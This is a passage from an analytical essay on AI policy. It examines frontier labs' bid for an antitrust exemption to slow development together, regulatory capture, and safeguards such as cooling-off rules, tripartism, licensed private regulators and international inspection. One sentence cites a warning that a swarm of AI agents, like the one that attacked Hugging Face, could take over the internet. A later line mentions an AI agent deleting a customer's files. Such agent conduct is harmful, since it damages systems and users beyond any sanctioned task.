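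Labs that share safety information usually remain free to decide what to build. Courts generally weigh the effects of such exchanges instead of condemning them outright. The danger is that some information can help labs enforce a cartel agreement as well as a safety agreement. If every lab knows how much computing power the others are using to train models, it can check whether they are keeping either kind of agreement.

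Companies have much more freedom when they ask the government for a law. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1961, trucking companies sued railroads that had campaigned for laws against trucking and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from seeking a law together, even if they want it to hurt a rival. The Associated Press reports that the Buist plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

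Competition law therefore offers little protection against entry-barrier capture. It may forbid four labs from agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI, yet allow them to lobby together for a law that imposes the same limit on everyone. Needing a law makes the companies' plans public and lets legislators reject them, but it also gives the companies another reason to seek influence over legislators.

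### The companies' argument

The argument for a waiver has five premises:

1. AI's risks are growing faster than labs are learning to control them.
2. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't.
3. Labs could slow down together if outsiders checked that each kept its word.
4. Competition law makes such an agreement risky, so the government has to permit it.
5. Labs would use the extra time to make their models safer.

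Amodei supports the first premise by warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The attack is well documented, but the forecast is his own judgement. Karpf doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, but agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. The second premise depends on how much a lab gains by racing alone.

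The third premise is weaker because Meta refused to join. Altman's statement also casts some doubt on the fourth, since OpenAI evidently thought that at least part of the work was already legal. The companies might need a waiver to limit the pace of development but not to exchange safety research. If so, they should say which of these they want it for.

On the fifth premise, Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But an agreement to slow down doesn't ensure that labs use the time well. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year and spend $8 billion on keeping up with the other. If both cut that to $5 billion and keep their customers, each one's profit rises from $2 billion to $5 billion. They would gain as a cartel does, without raising prices, and might spend none of the savings on safety.

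### "Moat-digging"

The Trump administration rejected the request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies want as broad and reports that they have approached both Congress and federal regulators. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The "moat-digging" charge assumes that an exemption would protect the leading labs from competitors and that they want it for that reason.

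An antitrust exemption alone would do little to protect the leading labs from rivals. It would let labs agree to slow down, but the agreement would bind only those that joined, and the others could catch up in the meantime. Meta, which stayed out, reached the frontier within a month. To keep rivals out, the leading labs would also need a requirement that outsiders could not avoid, such as a compulsory and expensive licence.

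Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, raised a better objection. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits. With both, the leading labs could agree on a standard that suits them and then persuade Congress to impose it on everyone else. But someone who is sincerely worried would also have reason to ask for both. If Amodei believes a catastrophe could be less than a year away, he has reason to want a law and a temporary arrangement until Congress passes one.

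Critics had voiced this suspicion before the waiver request. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published before the September essay, described Amodei's fears as convenient for crushing his competition. In August, David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

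Anthropic defended itself in an August post, which The Code reproduced, by saying that it tries to design proposals that slow down leading labs and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for less capable ones. This is a good answer to the claim that its proposals would crush start-ups. It is less reassuring for a challenger that has just grown past the threshold, and an exemption in a state law doesn't show how a private agreement between labs would treat newcomers.

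President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", so he might have opposed the waiver even if it posed no threat to competition. However, Amodei notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which suggests that the administration objects more to a shared limit on the pace of AI development than to outside inspection.

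### Safety talks without an exemption

In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They don't oppose talks between labs, and they propose a way to structure them until there is "real leadership" in Washington. They treat the need to discuss safety as separate from the need for special legal protection, whereas the companies link the two.

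The request could be a ruse only if existing law already allows useful safety talks and the companies know this. Altman's willingness to start without an exemption supports the first point. But the more modest the talks are, the less they help control the pace of development. If labs need a common limit on that pace to avoid a disaster, their existing freedom to exchange test results does not solve the problem, and anyone who rejects the exemption has to explain who else will set the limit.

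Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its contributors how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that existing law can cope but guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The experts gave several reasons:

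- Industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.
- Congress might write an exemption that technology soon makes obsolete, while agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily.
- A standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with safety concerns within current law.
- If companies can't be trusted to put safety first, the government should regulate them directly.

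In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, Wheeler likewise wants to ensure that labs' decisions serve the public interest.

One expert disagreed that ordinary antitrust analysis can handle a slowdown. The expert argued that if agencies accept safety as a reason for less competition, they are weighing competition against a different kind of benefit, which *Professional Engineers* may forbid. Accepting that justification could also invite many others. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, although guidance can't overrule the Supreme Court. If the expert is right about the case, guidance could explain which safety talks are legal but could not legalize a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI.

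Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Such a letter would not have stopped Buist, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to want Congress to pass an exemption instead. That exemption could take away customers' ability to challenge the agreement in court, so Congress has reason to be careful.

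### The pleas in December

By the end of November, Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In September he had described the second step of his plan as coordination between companies, with government support for some of it, but he now describes it as democratic governments and industry working together. This version is easier to defend against the charge that the companies are running a cartel, because elected officials would help set the pace.

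Amodei also made two requests that fit poorly with a search for protection. In remarks quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that complying with the law should not shield companies from liability. In June, Anthropic had been willing to accept a federal law that pre-empted state safety rules, provided it was at least as strong as the company's own framework. A company seeking protection would more naturally move towards a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits. These are only public positions, though, and they will be easier to judge once Congress starts amending a bill.

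Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and supports both requests, criticises Anthropic for the opposite reason to the administration's. He argues that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence and that even its idea of good safety practice is woefully inadequate. If he is right, letting the leading labs write the standard risks making it too weak, even if it keeps nobody out of the market.

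On 2 December, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote in an Axios column that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits on competition. They took this as a sign that AI companies "don't trust themselves, or each other". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and added that perhaps the companies just want to cement their position and block new competitors. The pleas alone don't establish either explanation. The leading labs could be frightened and also know that a limit would benefit them.

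### A cartel, capture or neither

A cartel is different from regulatory capture. If the four companies secretly agreed to slow down, they may have broken the law and harmed their customers, but they would not have captured a regulator, because no public rule would have changed. The administration has opposed an exemption, so for now there is no favourable policy to apply the counterfactual test to.

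If Congress passes an exemption next year, showing industry influence would require knowing whether senators would have passed it without the labs' requests, so the origin of the clause in the 2026 defence bill would be important evidence. Showing harm would require comparing the exemption with what would have happened without it. If Congress would have done nothing and the labs would have kept racing, a private agreement with outside inspectors might leave the public safer. If Congress was close to passing a binding speed limit and settled for a private agreement instead, the exemption would be weak-rule capture.

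Entry-barrier capture would require another step. The labs might use the exemption to agree on a test they can all afford, then lobby Congress to require it of every developer, even though a cheaper test would provide the same safety. Labs could also capture the antitrust agencies without a new law, by persuading officials to ignore a harmful agreement.

A refusal can also result from capture. Nvidia, Meta and some investors oppose limits on development. If they persuaded the administration to block an agreement that would have made the public safer, that would be weak-rule capture, even though officials would call the refusal a defence of competition. The evidence that they did so is thin, since Trump already opposed strict AI rules.

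### The terms that would matter

The labs' motives are hard to verify, but outsiders could read the terms of a written agreement. Five of those terms would help show whether the agreement mainly protected the public or the labs.

| Term | More like safety coordination | More like a cartel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the pace | A public body, using published criteria | The labs, in private |
| Who verifies | Outsiders who can publish their findings | The labs, by sharing their plans |
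| Newcomers | Free to catch up, then subject to the same limit | Barred, or burdened with costs that leaders can easily pay |
| When it ends | On a set date, or when models pass a stated test | When the labs decide |
| Foreign labs | Can join on equal terms | Kept out to protect members' sales |

Amodei's September plan handles verification well. Because evaluators would work inside each lab, the labs would not need to exchange the plans that a cartel would want. It is weaker on who sets the pace, because the labs would coordinate the limits themselves. His November proposal for legislation improves on this, provided that the labs don't end up writing the law.

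How an agreement should treat newcomers is less obvious. If it exempted them completely, they could overtake its members and build the same dangerous systems, and the members would soon abandon it. If it applied every requirement to them from their first day, many would never become competitors. A limit that applies only from a certain level of capability avoids both problems. A small lab could grow without restriction until its models were as dangerous as the leaders', and then it would have to wait too.

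Permission for labs to slow down together should have an end date, because the labs may want to keep it longer than safety requires. Slowing down saves them money on computing power, so they would have a reason to say that safety research hadn't caught up even after it had. A public body should therefore decide whether the conditions for speeding up again have been met, or the permission should expire unless Congress renews it.

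Foreign labs are the hardest case because an agreement among American companies would not slow Chinese labs. It could still slow the race at home and let evaluators test methods that governments might later use in a treaty. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government could still see an American agreement as an attempt to exclude its labs, though this would be less likely if the members invited those labs to join under equal inspection.

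An American waiver would not protect the companies abroad either. EU competition law covers agreements that companies carry out in the European market, wherever they are based, so Google and OpenAI might also need the European Commission to accept the arrangement. The EU allows some restrictive agreements if they promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but that test is awkward to apply to an agreement to slow progress.

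## Safeguards against capture

Officials need to understand the labs' models to judge a slowdown agreement or write a safety test, and most people who understand those models work for the labs. A regulator may therefore know too little to make good rules unless it works closely with the industry, but doing so may end its independence.

Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Without contact with labs, it recognises 10 of the dangerous ones and blocks them. If it works closely with labs, it recognises 18 but lets half of those through as favours, so it blocks only 9. Barring officials from later jobs at labs might reduce the share let through to a quarter, and the regulator would then block 13 or 14. But if the ban also deterred so many experts from joining that the regulator recognised only 12 dangerous models, it would block 9 again.

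The table lists the main safeguards, the influence each one limits, and how far governments had adopted them by early December 2026.

| Safeguard | Influence it limits | Already in use | Still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public experts | Dependence on labs' knowledge | Testing institutes in the US and Britain, the EU's AI Office | Pay close to what labs offer |
| Compulsory reporting and access | Selective disclosure | EU AI Act, some US state laws | A US federal testing duty |
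| Disclosure of meetings | Private lobbying | European Commission and Parliament | A US register of individual meetings |
| Cooling-off periods | The revolving door | Limits on lobbying by former senior officials in the US, Britain and the EU | Stricter rules for AI |
| Independent research money | Influence through academics | Some public computing programmes | Funding on the scale of the labs' own |
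| A seat for public-interest groups | Closed negotiations | Consultation | Equal access and a right to sue |
| Limits on contact with industry | Early and informal access | Tobacco control | A version for AI |
| Licensed private regulators | Government's lack of technical methods | Other industries, such as medical devices | The FRONTIER Act and similar plans |

### Experts, reports and access

A regulator with its own engineers can check a lab's claims without relying on the lab. But Dickinson cites a 2025 report in which the US Government Accountability Office found "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and partly blamed uncompetitive pay. Wei and colleagues suggest better salaries and working conditions, which would also make officials less eager to leave for a lab. But if a lab pays an engineer $900,000 and the government pays $150,000, doubling the government salary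 still leaves a gap of $600,000. Higher pay is therefore more likely to attract people who already want to work for the public than to remove the temptation to leave.

Britain's AI Security Institute created Inspect, a free software framework that outside testers also use to evaluate models. This is a counterexample to Hadfield and Clark, who doubt that government engineers would develop new ways to test AI, because governments do not reward that kind of risk. A greater danger is that companies lobby to cut such an institute's budget, or that most of its staff come from two or three labs and share those labs' assumptions.

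Even an expert can't assess results that a lab keeps secret. Compulsory reporting removes the lab's choice to withhold them. In the earlier example of 100 labs, officials could identify every lab with a bad result once they knew which labs had run the test. The European Commission can now demand information from developers of general-purpose models, as it did after the summer's hacking incidents, and can evaluate the models itself. METR, by contrast, could examine Anthropic's evidence only with the company's consent.

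Companies can still influence what they have to report. A 2024 Chinese technical standard described by Hadfield and Clark requires developers to assemble at least 2,000 test questions for a generative AI service. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. These figures make compliance easy to check, but a company that writes its own questions can choose easy ones. Outside testers could prevent this by writing some of the questions and keeping them secret until the test.

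### Meetings, jobs and research money

Disclosure of meetings makes private lobbying visible. It let campaigners count how often EU officials met companies while negotiating the AI Act, but the count doesn't show what the companies asked for. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such disclosure might help slightly, and most of the experts doubted that transparency alone could restrain companies. Publishing the documents that companies give officials would be more useful, since outsiders could then compare each request with the next draft of the rule. Companies might respond by making their requests at dinners and conferences, so the disclosure requirement would have to cover those too.

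A cooling-off period bars former officials from lobbying old colleagues or taking certain jobs for a fixed time. There is good evidence that the prospect of a job can influence officials' decisions. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms and companies that later hired them. Delay also makes a former official's contacts less valuable, because some of those contacts leave government. If a quarter leave each year, 56 per cent remain after two years.

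The rules have gaps, however. A ban on lobbying may still allow a former minister to advise a lab on strategy, and a captured government can grant exemptions. One expert told Wei and colleagues that checks for conflicts of interest are less rigorous in AI than in older fields because ethics offices don't know what jobs at AI companies involve. Training those offices would cost little and, unlike a long employment ban, would not discourage experts from joining the government.

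For academics, the equivalent safeguard is money, data and computing power that don't come from companies. A researcher who can study a large model on a public computer has less to lose by criticising the lab that built it. But public programmes can depend on companies too. The National AI Research Resource, which the US government launched as a pilot in 2024, relied partly on contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. A charity that owns shares in a lab would have a similar conflict of interest. Public money is safer in this respect, though a government that wants its country's labs to outcompete foreign ones may prefer not to fund their critics.

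### A third party at the table

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which would give public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that wanted a harmful favour would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator.

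The EU code of practice shows how much tripartism differs from consultation. The groups that commented on drafts did not know what changes Google and Microsoft had requested in their papers to member states. Under tripartism, a group representing victims of discrimination could have read those papers and responded to them before the third draft.

Evidence from workplaces suggests that a third party, such as a union, can strengthen enforcement. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that American safety inspectors visited unionised factories more often than others and imposed higher penalties there. But union members can see the hazards because they work in the factories, while a campaign group sees little of what happens inside an AI lab. The closest equivalent to union members would be the labs' own employees, who would need protection from dismissal if they took on this role.

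A public-interest group can also be captured, for instance by taking money from a lab's investors. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for its seat, so that a group that became too friendly with companies could lose it. This is harder in AI because potential members disagree about what the public needs. A group concerned with biological weapons might trade away protection against discrimination, or the reverse. Some test results are also too dangerous to share widely, so representatives would need security clearance, and the government could exclude its critics by denying them clearance.

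When companies have already captured a government, it is unlikely to invite critics in, and Birhane and colleagues recommend public campaigning instead. They point to activists who helped persuade the US government in 2021 to support suspending some patent rules for Covid-19 medical products. They also cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion but only moderate evidence that it can influence voting. They acknowledge that campaigns against the tobacco, oil and drug industries have often failed to restrain corporate power.

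### The tobacco rule

The strongest limit on contact with an industry is in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in accordance with national law. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulating them, and should do so openly. They should also refuse gifts and partnerships, reject voluntary codes as a substitute for law, and keep company employees out of delegations to treaty meetings.

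The guidelines treat the conflict between the tobacco industry and public health as irreconcilable. This makes sense because tobacco kills many of its regular users and health ministries can write a smoking ban without help from cigarette makers. AI is different because models have many beneficial uses, labs hold most of the expertise, and some labs ask for stricter rules than governments want. A regulator that avoided the labs would be like the isolated one in the opening example, which missed half of the dangerous models.

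Parts of the tobacco rule would still suit AI. Officials could let labs supply facts but exclude them from decisions. A lab's engineers would explain on the record how a model behaves and what a test costs, then leave before officials decide how much risk to accept. Governments could also bar companies from drafting rules or sitting in national delegations. Under the guidelines, governments should treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others, and the same principle would be useful for countries that invest in their own AI labs.

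The rule's weakness is that officials judge for themselves which meetings are necessary. A captured official could judge every meeting necessary, so the rule depends on outsiders who can see the list of meetings and object.

### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed a different way to obtain expertise. Governments would decide what regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve it, and every AI company would have to hire one. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time. Hadfield and Clark's later version applies the idea to biological weapons. A panel of experts would license companies whose tests could give high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make certain toxins. Labs would choose among these companies on cost and efficiency, and the panel would revoke the licence of any company whose methods failed.

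*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a licensed private body would audit participating labs every year. In return, victims could not sue these labs for harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the lab had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This legal protection might attract labs to the scheme, but it would also be worth a lot of money to them. If an audit were weak, the public would lose the right to sue in those cases and gain little safety.

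Hadfield and Clark give two reasons why regulatory markets might resist capture: a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and those regulators would have a reason to expose competitors who cheat. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of the regulators in a large market.

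Having several regulators protects the public only if labs can't choose among them, because a lab that can choose needs only one lenient regulator. If each of five regulators has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lenient, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is. If the government assigned regulators at random, a lab's chance of getting a lenient one would fall to 10 per cent, the same as with a single regulator. But regulators would then compete less for customers, and that competition was meant to encourage them to develop better tests.

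Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that will judge them favourably. They model how a government could reward regulators for being thorough. A thorough regulator spends 1 more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a careless one never does. The government can offer 1.2 either as a bounty, which it pays only when a regulator catches unsafe behaviour, or as vigilance pay, which it gives to every regulator but takes back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. The table gives each regulator's profit.

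| How the labs behave | Thorough, with bounty | Careless, with bounty | Thorough, with vigilance pay | Careless, with vigilance pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because labs can learn to adapt to their regulator. When they do, a thorough regulator has nobody to catch, so it never earns the bounty and does better by being careless. With vigilance pay, a thorough regulator earns 0.2, while a careless one loses its payment and earns nothing. In the simulations, bounties had almost no effect on safety, while vigilance pay made many regulators thorough and deterred much of the unsafe behaviour. Vigilance pay did not always work. As the first row shows, regulators can save money by relaxing once labs are always safe, and labs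 may then become unsafe again.

The model does not include capture, but its payoffs indicate how much companies would have to pay regulators to undo the scheme. With vigilance pay, a thorough regulator earns only 0.2 more than a careless one when labs adapt, so labs could make carelessness more profitable by paying careless regulators slightly more than that. If the government raised its payment to 3, the bribe would have to exceed 2, which might still be cheap for a lab that expected to release a valuable model first. Bova and colleagues warn that such bribes could outweigh any government incentive, and that captured regulation may be worse than none because it reassures people who would otherwise act. The scheme also needs public experts, because it depends on the government discovering when a regulator has missed something.

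Experience in other industries supports the worry about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave good ratings to many bad securities, and the banks that issued them usually chose and paid the agencies. Hadfield and Clark blame the lack of government oversight and the agencies' protection from lawsuits. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed repeated warnings that the American aviation regulator was poorly supervising Boeing's own safety checks.

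Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed, but they suggest that auditing can work better when companies can't choose their own auditors.

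Hadfield and Clark recognise that if only a few labs build the most capable AI models, there may not be enough business to support several regulators. With so few customers, a regulator might close if it lost a single large one, so it would find it hard to fail a model.

### Making fewer rules

Dickinson would avoid capture by having fewer rules for companies to influence. General laws on fraud, negligence and contracts already apply to AI, and judges can adapt them as cases arise. A company can get Congress to write an exemption into an AI statute more easily than it can change a principle that thousands of courts apply to every industry. Dickinson also argues that legislators can't know enough to write detailed rules well. After a century of study, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so he doubts that anyone can write wise rules for generative AI now. Once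 legislators write a guess into law, it may be hard to change.

This is a good argument against detailed rules that are hard to update. It is a weaker argument for relying on general law to prevent capture, because companies can lobby to limit that too. According to Ball, many American states have capped certain damages and given companies defences against lawsuits when their products complied with federal rules. Ball considers these reforms beneficial on the whole, but they show that legislators can change general law under pressure.

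Courts also act mostly after someone has suffered harm. They develop the law slowly, since very few injury cases reach trial, and Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded goes to victims. These faults are tolerable when an AI agent deletes a customer's files, but serious when a model could help someone start an epidemic, because no lab could compensate all the victims. General law also gives governments little to coordinate on. A country can promise others that it will require a particular test, but it can't easily promise that its judges will eventually make labs careful.

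A compromise would be to write only a few rules, for the dangers that courts handle worst, and to give each an expiry date. Companies would have fewer clauses to lobby over, but they could try again to weaken each rule whenever it came up for renewal.

### International bodies

An international body that checked AI models could be captured by companies or by governments acting for them. The first safeguard would be to fund it through compulsory dues set by a fixed formula, because governments that give voluntarily can choose what the money is for. The World Health Organization has long got most of its budget from voluntary contributions, many of which donors restrict to particular programmes. An AI body that relied on such contributions might avoid inspecting a large donor's labs. It would also need computing power and access to models, which labs might offer free, as Anthropic did for METR.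 A treaty could instead require labs to provide access, and the body could buy computing power with its compulsory dues.

Companies can also capture an international body through its leaders and representatives. The Basel Committee's former chairman helped to found the large banks' main lobby group, so an AI body would need cooling-off periods for its own leaders. If each country named its own representatives, a captured government could send someone from its leading lab. A common rule on conflicts of interest would help, provided other members could reject a nominee who broke it.

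Inspection also involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence. A country's own experts understand its labs best but may want to protect them. Foreign experts have less reason to protect the labs, but the labs may fear losing trade secrets to them. Mixed teams could test a model at the lab and take away only the results. Countries' power to choose their inspectors should also be limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members can object to particular inspectors, which protects them from spies but could also help a government keep out the most capable inspectors.

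Mutual verification, in which members check one another, could expose a government that has signed an agreement but favours its companies too much to enforce it. In the earlier example of three countries, a testing law costs each adopter's industry 10 and brings every country a benefit of 4. Suppose C signs but lets its labs skip the tests. It gets 8 from A's and B's laws at no cost, compared with a net gain of 2 if it keeps its promise. If A and B find out, they drop their laws and C gets nothing. An impartial government would keep its promise if inspectors caught cheating at least 75 per cent of the time, because cheating would then bring an expected gain of no more than 2.

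Suppose C's government has an industry weight of 1.1, so it counts the cost as 11 and values keeping its promise at only 1. Inspectors would have to catch cheating at least 87.5 per cent of the time to deter it. Even a slight bias towards industry therefore requires much better inspection.

The voting rules should also make inspections hard to block, since a captured government will try to stop an inspection of its own labs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. An AI agreement could copy this rule. But no country demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a demand in return, so some inspections should be routine and not require one member to accuse another.

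Mutual verification can expose a departure from agreed rules without ending it, as happened in banking. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee began sending teams from member countries to check one another's banking laws. In 2014 it judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with Basel III, partly because EU law let banks hold less capital against some derivatives. The review made the departure public, so outsiders could ask who had wanted it, but the EU kept the exemption. Exposure is likely to change a captured government's behaviour only if other members can also penalise it, for example by refusing to accept its test results.

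Private regulators could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark point out that an effort to harmonise medical device rules, begun in 1992, failed after 20 years. Under their plan, each country would decide which private regulators to license, so countries would not need identical rules. A lab could use one regulator to enter several markets. It might lobby one country to license its preferred regulator, but other countries could still refuse. That protection would disappear if countries automatically accepted one another's licences, since a lab could then get approval through whichever government was easiest to persuade.

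Ball sees no current path to a global system for governing AI, given the rivalry between the United States and China, and would rather develop methods at home that other countries could adopt later. The international network of testing institutes allows a modest start on coordination, because its members can already run tests together. Two institutes could test the same model separately and publish any disagreement between their results. This would not require a treaty, and it would make it harder for a government to hide that it had weakened its own tests to please a lab.
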